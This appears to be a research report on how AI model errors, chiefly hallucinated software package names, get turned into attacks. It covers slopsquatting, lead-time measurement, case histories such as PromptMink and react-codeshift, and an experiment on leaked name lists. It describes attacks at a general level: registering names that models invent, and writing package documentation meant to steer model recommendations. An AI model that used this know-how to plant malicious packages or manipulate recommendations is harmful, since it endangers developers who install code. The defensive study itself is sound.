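# Forecasting Which AI Model Errors Attackers Will Exploit

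## How a harmless model error becomes an attack, and how the delay is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next based on patterns in its training data. A name can sound likely even if nothing by that name exists, so models regularly present nonexistent things, such as court cases or pieces of software, as real. This is usually called *hallucination*. Some of these errors recur often enough that other people can anticipate them and plan accordingly.

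The plainest example is in software, where programmers install much of their code ready-made, by name, from a *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected almost 200,000 programming answers from five models in April 2026 and found 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models wrote them. By November somebody had registered one of those names on npm and put malware in the package, which npm then removed. A developer who tried to install that package in April would have got an error message, but after the registration the same answer from the same model would have delivered the attacker's code. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

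A *failure mode* is a regular, repeatable error or weakness that a model shows with no attacker present, such as inventing package names. *Conversion* is the step at which a failure mode is first put to deliberate malicious or manipulative use, according to documented evidence. Registering the names that models invent is called slopsquatting, but it is hard to establish that a registration is a deliberate attack on this failure mode. Churilov infers no intent from a registration, because researchers and defenders reserve names too. Even if the package contains malware, the attacker may not have got the name from a model. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package, so an attacker could also have chosen them to exploit typing mistakes.

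Model errors can do more harm in *agents*, models that act as well as answer, for example by browsing, installing software or sending messages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that a manipulation that once produced a bad answer can now trigger actions across files and connected services. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes one such case for the security company Aikido. A model had combined the names of two real npm tools into the name of a package that didn't exist. The name appeared publicly on 17 October 2025 in a batch of machine-written instruction files for agents, and copies spread to 237 code repositories. On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, before an attacker could. Downloads of such a package normally stop after the first day, but this one continued to get between one and four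 a day, which Eriksen interprets as agents trying to run it.

Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, and they sometimes follow instructions in it. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

### Five stages and the evidence that dates them

Between the first sighting of an error and its routine abuse lie several events, each with its own kind of evidence.

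| Stage | What dates it | How the date can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | A bug report, forum post or paper that treats the error as a nuisance | Users may have seen it earlier and written nothing down |
| Published as a risk | The first public text to say that someone could exploit the error | An earlier warning may sit somewhere obscure |
| Demonstrated by researchers | A paper, talk or harmless test in which the exploit works | It may work in the laboratory and fail on real products |
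| Used maliciously | An incident report, a malware record, a registry's removal notice | The report may trail the attack by months |
| In wide use | Counts of victims, or reports from several unconnected sources | There is no agreed threshold |

MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps widely used catalogues of attack techniques, has a similar but coarser scale. ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems, gained a "Technique Maturity" field in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives three levels. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a mock attack or on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the website's filter for this field as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones. Reaching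 Realized is roughly equivalent to conversion. But the levels don't record when a technique reached each stage, and none of them covers an error that people have noticed but nobody has yet tried to exploit.

Ordinary software flaws better show how hard the dating is. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to date the events in the life of 3,758 flaws with some evidence of exploitation. They treat the date of the earliest evidence for each event as the latest the event could have happened. Of their 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 are only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Another 875 come from first-hand detection, nearly all of it by honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to be attacked.

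In an earlier run of the same measurement, one data collector had recorded published exploit code as exploitation. As a result, 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) were days when somebody released a method, with no evidence of an attack. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy reclassified those entries, the number of flaws that appeared to have been exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. The same mistake is easy to make with reports on AI weaknesses, because a headline about researchers hijacking a chatbot looks much like one about criminals doing it.

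### One history, three lead times

*Lead time* is the time between two named stages. In an invented example, users complain about a failure mode in January 2023. In June 2023 a blog post warns that attackers could exploit it, in March 2024 researchers show that they can, and in September 2024 a security company reports the first real attack. Defenders had twenty months of warning from the first complaint, fifteen from the blog post, and six from the demonstration. All three figures are correct, but someone who wants to argue that attackers are fast will quote six months. Without further qualification, lead time means the time from publication as a risk to first documented malicious use, which is fifteen months in this example.

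The choice matters just as much in real data. Among flaws where disclosure clearly came first, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report a median delay after disclosure of 13 days for a patch, 298 days for evidence of exploitation, and 610 days for public exploit code. These medians come from different sets of flaws, unequal in size, so they don't describe the sequence of events for a typical flaw. Results also depend on the dataset. An older study by Householder and colleagues, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, put the median wait for public exploit code at 2 days and the mean at 91. The mean was much higher because of a long tail of exploits that appeared slowly.

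### Attacks that come to light late, or never

Suppose the attack in the invented timeline, reported in September, had begun in June. Each lead time would then be three months shorter, at seventeen, twelve and three months, and the shortest would be half its original length.

Delays of this size are common. In October 2025, Koi Security flagged a malicious npm campaign that had been running since August. At least 80 of its 126 packages were still active when the company published its findings on 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions a much longer delay, in which a package that stole cloud credentials stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. By then it had been downloaded 37,100 times.

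Some attacks are never recorded. The US standards agency NIST warns that lists of known exploited flaws may not be comprehensive, and its *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes a statistical check on them. SecurityWeek quotes NIST's researchers as saying that maintainers previously had no way to measure how complete the lists were. Attacks that exploit model errors are probably even harder to track. A malicious package looks the same whether its victim mistyped a name or copied it from a chatbot, so an attack through a hallucination can be recorded as ordinary malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with attackers' own use of AI, since incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow confident attribution.

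Noticing an attack late makes the lead time computed from public documents too long, while overlooking an early warning makes it too short. The two errors may not cancel, so the estimate could be off in either direction.

### Cases that are still waiting

Some failure modes have no conversion date because, as far as anyone knows, they have not been converted into attacks. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, meaning that observation stopped before the event, so the wait is known only to be longer than the time observed. Censoring is common in medicine, where, as *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, some patients have not relapsed by the time a study closes.

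The tempting thing is to leave those cases out. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients from a distribution with a true median wait of 25, under a setup that leaves about 31% of cases unfinished on average. Dropping the unfinished cases gave a median of 22. Slow cases are the likeliest to be unfinished, so dropping them makes events look faster than they are. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gave 25.09. It keeps every case in the count for as long as anyone watched it:

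S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all event times tᵢ up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of cases still without the event at time t, dᵢ is the number of events at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of cases still waiting and under observation just before tᵢ. Suppose attackers exploited one of five failure modes after 6 months and another after 18, and the other three were still unexploited when last observed at 12, 24 and 30 months. Averaging the two exploited cases gives a wait of 12 months. Kaplan–Meier gives an unexploited share of 4/5 at month 6 and, with three cases still under observation just before month 18, 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53 at month 18. By this estimate, more than half of such failure modes remain unexploited after 18 months, which is already longer than the 12-month average.

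The popular claim that attackers are speeding up is hard to judge from curves that include only flaws attackers eventually exploited. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces such curves for software flaws, grouped by year of disclosure, in which recent groups are exploited much sooner. A flaw disclosed last year can be included only if attackers exploited it within about a year, whereas a flaw from 2018 could be included even if they took several years. The curves would therefore show some acceleration even if attackers had not changed. Attackers may still have sped up a lot, but these curves can't show how much of the apparent acceleration is real.

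A cruder fix is to use a fixed time window. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced a widely used forecasting tool for software flaws, estimated the chance of exploitation within 12 months of publication and used only flaws that its data had covered for all 12 months. This approach gives a *base rate*, the share of comparable failure modes, or of instances of one failure mode, that attackers exploit within a stated period. However, it excludes the newest cases and counts errors exploited after the window as unexploited.

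Some errors can also become permanently impossible to exploit. Eriksen's empty package took one name before it was used in an attack, so attackers can no longer claim it. A developer can eliminate a whole failure mode by training the error out of its models. Similarly, in medical studies, a patient who dies can no longer relapse, and treating such deaths as censored inflates the estimated risk of relapse. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant data in which this mistake put the five-year probability of relapse at 0.515, against 0.316 with deaths handled properly.

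### The errors nobody exploited

Famous attacks are a bad sample for learning what precedes attacks. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population that could collapse by chance alone, and it did so in 266 runs. They checked the data from just before each collapse for two popular warning signals, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the tendency of each value to resemble the last). Both appeared more often in that data than across the runs as a whole, although the same process had generated every run.

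The fallacy in their title is to confuse the probability of a signal given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given a signal. Bayes' theorem connects the two. With C for conversion and W for the supposed warning:

P(C | W) = P(W | C) × P(C) / P(W)

Suppose that attackers have exploited 10 of 50 known failure modes, and that researchers had already published working demonstrations of all 10, as well as 36 of the 40 that attackers left alone. The chance of conversion given a demonstration is then 10 in 46, or 22%, against a base rate of 20%. Knowing about a demonstration barely improves a forecast, even though one preceded every conversion. A *warning sign* is therefore defined as something observable before a conversion that is less common where no conversion followed.

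In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability rose before every known crash it examined, but also rose strongly seven times with no crash afterward. A study of crashes alone would have missed those seven cases. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies the right test to honey bees by checking whether the signal separates colonies that later collapse from colonies that survive. It finds that the signal does not give warnings that beekeepers could act on.

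A security catalogue's inclusion policy can create the bias. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attack behaviour, includes only techniques that real intruders have used. MITRE's *Contribute* page rules out hypothetical techniques and lab-only proofs of concept. That suits a defender who wants to know what attackers do now, but it gives a forecaster only conversions, with no unexploited cases for comparison. ATLAS is more useful for forecasting because it includes techniques that are only Feasible or Demonstrated, though errors that nobody has tested will also be missing there.

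### Whether, when and which

"Will attackers exploit this?" can mean whether anyone will ever exploit a kind of failure, when they will do so, or whether they will exploit a particular instance, such as a single invented name. People confuse these questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

Even with plenty of data, it is hard to separate whether an event will happen from when it will happen. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism* divides released prisoners into those who will eventually reoffend and those who will not, and models the timing only for the first group. The share who have not reoffended by time t is S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t), where p is the share who never will and S₀(t) is the share of eventual reoffenders who have not yet done so. But *survextrap*, which documents software for such models, notes that the same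 curve arises if everybody is at risk and the risk fades towards zero, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. Similarly, if five years pass without an attack after a warning about an AI model, the attack may still come or may never come. Any reason to prefer one conclusion has to come from other evidence, such as what the attack would cost and what it would earn.

Predicting which invented name someone will register is a separate problem from predicting that someone will register one. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. A forecaster who said in April that someone would register at least one of them was right. A forecaster who picked any single name and said that nobody would register it was also right about 99 times in 100. The first forecast might persuade a registry to prepare, but it would not tell the registry which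 names to block. Timing is just as hard to predict from these data. Among the registered names that Churilov had not published, the median wait was 89 days, but the count stopped after six months, so the median leaves out any later registrations.

An analyst can count the names in the denominator of a base rate, but counting kinds of failure requires judgement. For example, the analyst has to decide whether invented package names and invented web addresses are one failure mode or two, and the base rate depends on that decision.

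## Invented software package names

Attackers were exploiting wrong package names years before language models began to produce them. In *typosquatting*, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for programmers to make the same mistake. Durnas's Aikido article *What is Slopsquatting?* traces the practice on npm to at least 2017, when an attacker registered a popular package's name without its hyphen. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports that over the six years to 2024, researchers documented more than 1,200 attacks that relied on confusing package names.

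In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed *dependency confusion*, an attack that doesn't require a typing mistake. Companies often keep private packages on their own servers. If an outsider registers the name of one of these packages on a public registry, the company's installer may silently fetch the outsider's package instead. In *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion*, Nesbitt (2025) notes that Birsan gave the public copies high version numbers, and that the method scales poorly because each target needs its own investigation.

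By the time ChatGPT appeared, anyone could register a package name, installers fetched whatever package held it, and criminals had years of practice exploiting both. Models only added a new source of wrong names. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, came close to anticipating this. It considered whether such a model might suggest malicious or misspelled packages and rated the risk as low, but as Spracklen and colleagues point out, it did not explicitly consider packages that don't exist. An appendix looks for problems likely to grow serious later "even if they currently do not cause significant harm", but its examples are buggy, insecure and biased code.

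### The first warning and the first test

Lanyado (2023) gave the earliest clear warning about invented names in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, which the security company Vulcan Cyber published on 6 June. SiliconANGLE's *New report warns of cybersecurity risks in generative AI technology* (2023) covered it the same day. Lanyado asked ChatGPT common programming questions and checked whether the packages it recommended existed. For more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, ChatGPT recommended at least one package that did not exist. It did the same for more than 80 of 227 questions about Python.

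Lanyado also gave a reason to expect attacks. Typosquatting and similar tricks already looked suspicious, and defenders could detect them. An attacker could avoid those tricks by publishing a package under an invented name that ChatGPT was recommending.

In the same post, Lanyado demonstrated the risk by publishing a package on npm under a name that ChatGPT had suggested, then asking a similar question as if from a different user and getting the same name back. The package only reported which machine had installed it. In this case, the risk was therefore published and demonstrated by researchers on the same date. Lanyado also mentions earlier reports of ChatGPT inventing links, references and code libraries, but doesn't date them.

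Lanyado's earlier study used a simulated victim, which proves little about real ones. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published on 28 March 2024, describes a test with real downloads. Lanyado, by then at the company Lasso Security, uploaded an empty Python package under a name that models kept suggesting for a tool from Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The package got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Lanyado also found the mistaken install instruction in the documentation of a repository for research by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

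It isn't clear how many of those downloads a model caused. Automated scanners also download new packages, so Lanyado uploaded a second package with a nonsense name for comparison. Lanyado described the 30,000 downloads as authentic but didn't give the count for the nonsense package. The dates and figures also vary between accounts. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, puts the upload in January, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024 and calls their cause unclear. Some people may have copied Alibaba's instructions. Others may have guessed the name, because it is also the command that starts the real tool, as BoingBoing (2025) explains. Whatever the cause, an attacker with this name would have reached a lot of machines.

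### How often models invent names, and which ones recur

Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 answers. About half of the tasks were Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task called for. They then compared all the names with registry lists from January 2024. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist.

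The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 5.76% and 4.05%, far below the 22.2% and 24.2% in Lanyado's 2024 post. Some of the gap may be due to different units of measurement. The lower rates are shares of all packages named, whereas Lanyado's 2023 study counted questions that produced at least one invented name. If the 2024 post also counted questions, its figures would be higher because one answer can name several packages.

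For an attacker, the total matters less than whether a name comes up again for somebody else. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. The test repeated identical prompts, so it didn't measure how often someone who words the question differently would get the same name. Most names (81%) appeared in the output of only one model.

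Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. The figures below come from the corrected fourth version (November 2026), which checks names against the live registries. It also excludes a common false alarm, in which correct Python code refers to a real package by a module name that differs from the package name.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 16 | 5 |
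| Answers | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of packages named, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6–5.0% |
| Invented share, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model) |
| Lowest rate | 3.59% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Python | 15.8% on average | 4.4–6.0% |
| JavaScript | 21.3% on average | 1.7–2.9% |
| Different invented names | 205,474 | 2,282 |

The best commercial models have hardly improved on this measure in two years. The big change is in open models, though the 2026 figure rests on DeepSeek V3.2 alone. Churilov's replication is also inexact, because it took names only from install commands and import statements in the answers and didn't ask the models to list packages. That difference probably accounts for part of the large drop in the number of different names.

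Churilov's most useful finding for forecasting is that the models often invent the same package names. The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the names in the sample, but 42% of the cases in which a model named a nonexistent package (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered a small number of names could therefore cover a large share of these errors, across several companies' products. Churilov suggests that the models share these mistakes because they learned from similar public text, including tutorials that often call packages by informal names. If so, one developer can't remove the problem by retraining its own model.

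The shared names that are one character away from a real package's name make up about a quarter of all the invented mentions. Some of those packages may be obscure, so not all of the invented names would tempt a typosquatter.

Smaller models remain much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Wrongly counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Giving the models retrieved reference material cut the rate to 11.5%. A company that runs a small model on its own computers may therefore face a problem that users of the leading chatbots mostly avoid.

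### A name for the attack, and claims that it had begun

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Nesbitt, who writes about software registries, recalls that it came from a conversation with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation about logs of requests for packages that don't exist. In *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, an 8 April article for the security company Socket, Gooding (2025) credits Larson with the word and Nesbitt with popularizing it. Gooding adds that attackers "are catching on", but doesn't name an attack.

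Writers disagreed about whether attackers had begun to exploit invented package names. On 11 April, *AI slopsquatting... it's coming!* (Cimpanu, 2025) warned that such attacks were coming. Four days later, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that attackers were already uploading malware under invented names (quoted in Vumetric's *Slopsquatting*, 2025). In August, BoingBoing quoted Wikipedia as saying that nobody had yet reported such an attack.

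Some of the confusion came from the coverage of Lanyado's test. ITPro ran an article about a researcher's empty package under the headline *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, files The Register's *AI code suggestions sabotage software supply chain* (2025) under a heading that mentions "Potential Malware". Dating the first attack from headlines would probably have put it about two years too early.

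In The Register's *LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025), Larson said that without more transparency, it is difficult, and probably impossible, to work out how many attempted installs come from hallucinations. A registry can record that someone requested a package, but not where they got the name.

### A name that spread by copying

Eriksen registered the package react-codeshift in January 2026. This case is better traced than Lanyado's because the invented name has a known origin. The name blends jscodeshift and react-codemod, two tools for rewriting code, and first appeared among 47 instruction files that apparently no human had reviewed.

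Almost all of the 237 repositories that came to contain the name were direct copies of the original. One user had put it in more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated the file into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project. Lanyado and Spracklen's team studied how often a model would repeat its mistake, but here a model had to make the mistake only once, and people then copied it.

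Eriksen calls it "a real case of slopsquatting in practice", which is accurate except that there was no attacker. Nobody was harmed, and the continuing traffic was tiny compared with the average of more than 300 downloads a day for Lanyado's package. The name had been public for almost three months before Eriksen took it, and no attacker took it in that time. Attackers may not have been looking, or they may have looked and decided it wasn't worth the effort.

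### Did attackers use names that models invent?

A convincing case of malicious use would need a record of models producing the name before the attacker registered it, and some sign that the attacker knew models produced it. Security companies and journalists have linked three sets of malicious packages to AI recommendations, but none meets this standard.

The first packages of PromptMink, a campaign against cryptocurrency developers, appeared on npm in September 2025. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, a report for the security company ReversingLabs, Pezo (2026) attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, and counts 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. The attackers published bait packages that offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware, but pulled in other packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed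 one of the malicious packages on 7 October, the attackers published a replacement the same day and changed the bait to pull it in.

On 28 February 2026, a code change co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus added the campaign's malware to a crypto-trading agent. In January, a bot on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, had described using the same bait package because it contained a function the bot needed. But the attackers had chosen the packages' names themselves, and the packages existed before any model recommended them. Pezo thinks the glowing documentation was an attempt to make models recommend the packages, and points out that attackers can test such documentation on a model before releasing it. This is a reasonable inference from the style and number of the packages, but good documentation also attracts human programmers, and Pezo has no record of the attackers doing such tests.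 PromptMink is best classed as a probable attempt to influence model recommendations. An article about the campaign on longform.social likewise treats the use of hallucinated names as a separate attack that is still "on the horizon".

The unused-imports case is closer to slopsquatting. This npm package was confirmed malware, and its name is that of a real tool, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, without the first part. Durnas reports that it was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and uses it as an example of a package that an AI assistant might suggest. The attack is "already happening", according to the article's subtitle, but Durnas concedes that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. Durnas also doesn't document a model suggesting the name before the attacker registered it, so it's unclear whether a model invented it first. A person who half-remembered the real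 name could also have typed the short one, and Durnas lists old documentation and forum answers among the possible sources of the downloads.

Churilov found at least 23 package names that models were still suggesting in 2026, after registries had removed malware published under those names. An attacker may have chosen such a name because models kept inventing it, or models may have learned it from traces that the malicious package left online. The fact that a model suggests the name today therefore doesn't show whether the attacker got it from a model.

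The largest claimed case of slopsquatting dates from August 2026, when an attacker published more than 700 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term in its title, but the text says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026), which calls the malware WEL1DROPPER, attributes that wording to the researcher Paul McCarty. Other reports explain the names differently. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes an automated process that combined a few recurring terms with other words, and doesn't mention hallucination. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) says the names imitate widely used packages.

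None of these accounts compares the packages' names with names that models actually produce. Sonatype's explanation seems the most likely. Names invented by models should be as varied as the questions programmers ask, but many of these repeat a few terms, such as "bnpl", short for "buy now, pay later". Many of the packages also had version numbers starting with 35, and the malware refers to Russian financial companies. Birsan's dependency confusion also used high version numbers, so the attacker may have been trying to match private package names at such companies, though neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype proposes this. Either way, the campaign is evidence of mass-produced plausible names and not of slopsquatting.

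The best evidence so far that attackers exploit invented names is the malicious npm package in Churilov's data, because models certainly invented that name before the attacker registered it. But nothing shows that the attacker got the name from a model, and attackers register plausible names by the hundred, so the match could be a coincidence.

The lead time for slopsquatting depends on which of these cases was deliberate. Counting from Lanyado's warning in June 2023, it is at most 32 months if unused-imports was deliberate, and between 34 and 41 months if the package in Churilov's data was. If neither was, the case is still censored, with no known attack after 42 months.

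The delay is more likely due to older methods still working than to cost. Churilov's whole study needed about $1,160 of access to the models, and registering a name is free. In a review of malicious packages from August 2026, the security company Xygeni (2026) found attackers increasingly copying names that people already trust, such as those of real tools and protocols. Lanyado expected attackers to move on from imitation because defenders had learned to spot it, but so far most don't seem to have needed to.

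### What the registries did with the warning

The registries' main defences date from the fight against typosquatting. npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones. Many of Churilov's shared names are one character from a real package, so Durnas goes too far in arguing that this doesn't help because invented names don't resemble anything. But nearly all of those near-matches are Python names, which npm's rule doesn't cover. Larson told Claburn (2025) that work was under way to better detect misspellings of top projects on PyPI. Larson also advised users to check packages before installing them, and organizations to keep their own approved selection.

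Some naming rules block invented names by accident. Lanyado found in 2024 that many of the names that models invented for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft and Google, so outsiders couldn't register them. npm has a similar prefix called a *scope*, which belongs to one account or organization. When Churilov sent the shared names to Socket in April 2026, Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 npm names. The other four were in a scope that already had an owner.

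Churilov also tried to warn the registries directly. PyPI's security team reviewed the list and replied that its rules already blocked some of the names. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. Its support site redirected them to a bug-bounty programme, which pays for reports of security flaws and didn't suit a list of unregistered names.

Otherwise, the registries mostly act after a malicious package is published, by removing it and, on npm, holding its name so that nobody else can take it. That worked for unused-imports, but it is slow against an attacker who publishes hundreds of packages. In the August campaign, each account uploaded only a few packages. Sonatype points out that npm may therefore have to find and review every account and package separately while the attacker creates more.

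## Does publishing invented package names attract attackers?

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of package names that all five models invented. The next day, the list became public by mistake. It stayed in Churilov's open code repository and an open research archive until 7 November, and someone else's copy is still online. People who want researchers to withhold such names fear this kind of leak. The leak also let Churilov test that fear by comparing how often people registered the leaked names with how often they registered the study's other names, which had never been public.

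### How the comparison works

Churilov settled on the groups and the statistical test before looking up any name in a registry. But he kept the plan in a local repository, so nobody else can confirm its date.

The published group has 104 names. Thirteen of them also appeared in early versions of the paper, and the other 91 were only in the leaked list. The unpublished group has 2,178 names. A registration counts if it happened after a name's exposure began and no later than 7 November.

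All five models invented every published name, but no more than four invented any unpublished name. An attacker who questioned several models would therefore see the published names more often, even if the list had never been published. To reduce this problem, the main test limits the unpublished names to those that exactly four models invented, and it compares names of similar length that the models produced about equally often. That leaves 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

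| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar names (main test) | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 | −2.0 (−6.9 to +2.5) |
| Similar names, PyPI only | 0 of 76 | 2 of 97 | −2.1 (−7.2 to +3.0) |
| Similar names, npm only | 0 of 11 | 0 of 4 | 0 (−49.0 to +25.9) |
| All names | 1 of 104 | 24 of 2,178 | −0.1 (−1.1 to +4.2) |

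Publication had no visible effect. The registration rate was 1.0% for published names and 1.1% for unpublished names. The only published name to be registered was one of the 13 in the paper, and it was registered 47 days after it appeared there. Churilov examined the package without running it and found no code inside. None of the 91 names in the leaked list were registered. One registration is at most weak evidence that people read papers more than obscure repositories, because a name picked at random from the 104 would come from the paper about 13% of the time.

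### What the experiment was too small to see

The confidence interval for the main test excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. From a starting rate of 1% or 2%, an increase of that size would more than double registrations, so the interval does not rule out a doubling. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, the chance that nobody would register any of the 87 published names would still be 0.98⁸⁷, or about 17%. If the rate had tripled, the chance would be about 7%.

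Churilov also calculates how large an effect the test was likely to detect. With groups of this size, publication would have had to raise the rate from 1% to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. This is compatible with the narrower interval because the 10.5% figure does not depend on the results, while the interval shows which effects fit them. A very large effect fits poorly with zero registrations.

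The leak also gave the list little publicity. The open archive recorded 20 downloads, and one person copied the repository, so attackers may never have seen the list.

Many of the published names may not have been available to attackers. PyPI's team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on the original list open to registration, and Socket counted 12 on npm. If those counts still hold, outsiders could have registered at most 53 of the 104 published names, and the one registration would be about 2% of those. Nobody has made the same count for the unpublished names, so it isn't clear which way this skews the comparison.

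### How often somebody registers an invented name

The experiment is more informative about the base rate than about publication, because the base rate draws on all 2,282 names. People registered 25 of them in the 191 days from 30 April to 7 November. If registrations continued at the same pace for a full year, the share would be

1 − (1 − 25/2,282)^(365/191) ≈ 2.1%

or about 48 names. Allowing for chance in a count of 25, the yearly figure could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 3.1%.

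Registrations may have slowed, however. The last registration of an unpublished name came 153 days after the start, at the end of September, and none followed in the remaining five weeks. If the 24 registrations had been spread at random over the whole period, a final gap that long would occur only about 1 time in 200. So 2% a year is a reasonable working estimate, but it may be somewhat high. If registrations had stopped, the figure for the year would stay at 1.1%.

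Of the 24 unpublished names that gained an owner, only one is known to have carried malware. Another holds an empty package that its publisher describes as a reservation. The other 22 hold packages whose files Churilov did not inspect. The confirmed rate of malicious registration is 1 in 2,282 over six months, or 0.04%. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious, the rate would be 1.0%.

The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range. Models invent names that sound like useful software, and programmers pick names the same way. The security company Aikido notes that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented were names of real JavaScript packages. Some of the 22 may be new projects whose creators never saw a model suggest the name. Finding out how many would require tracking a third group of names, equally plausible but never produced by a model, which Churilov's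 experiment did not include.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a far higher figure, but it is not a registration rate. The study tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 package recommendations as hallucinated. About half of the names already existed on PyPI. The study calls those packages squats or low-quality lookalikes, but its classifier had flagged them because their descriptions looked suspicious. One name accounts for 36 of the flags, and at least one other belongs to a project that the study's own list attributes to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Churilov excluded names that already existed when the models produced them, so only Churilov's figure shows how often an unregistered name later gets registered.

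Defenders also register invented names, which adds to the count. In a Python forum thread, *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a programmer describes registering a large group of names that models seemed likely to suggest, "before attackers catch wise". Most replies were critical. One person said that bulk registration breaks PyPI's rules and that the programmer should instead ask the administrators to prohibit the names. Another objected that legitimate projects would now need a stranger's permission to use them. In registry data, such a campaign would look like a sudden rise in registrations of invented names.

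### Following the research, or arriving independently

Churilov's list had never included 24 of the 25 registered names, so almost everyone who registered one did so without the list's help. They may not have found the names by querying models either. The names that all five models invent make up 42% of invented mentions, so they should have accounted for about ten of the 25 registrations if people had chosen names in proportion to how often models produce them. They accounted for only one, partly because registry rules block some of these names. Still, the pattern looks more like people arriving at plausible names in other ways than like attackers choosing the errors most useful to them.

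Of the suggested names, 23 are known to have a malware history, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. Attackers had used them before Churilov collected the answers, so no leak in 2026 could have led those attackers to the names. This is further evidence that attackers and models can end up with the same name without anyone publishing a list, whether or not the attackers consulted models.

Churilov calls these invented package names natural targets for slopsquatting. The 13 npm names are less at risk because the registry now holds them. Churilov does not report whether outsiders could register the ten PyPI names again.

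Research can quickly draw imitators under other conditions. Within days of Birsan disclosing dependency confusion in February 2021, Sonatype (2021) found more than 275 imitation packages on npm. Many copied Birsan's code, comments and version numbers. Most were labelled as research, and Sonatype believed that the people publishing them were hoping for bug bounties, since Birsan had earned more than $130,000 that way. Sonatype warned that real attacks could be hidden among the packages.

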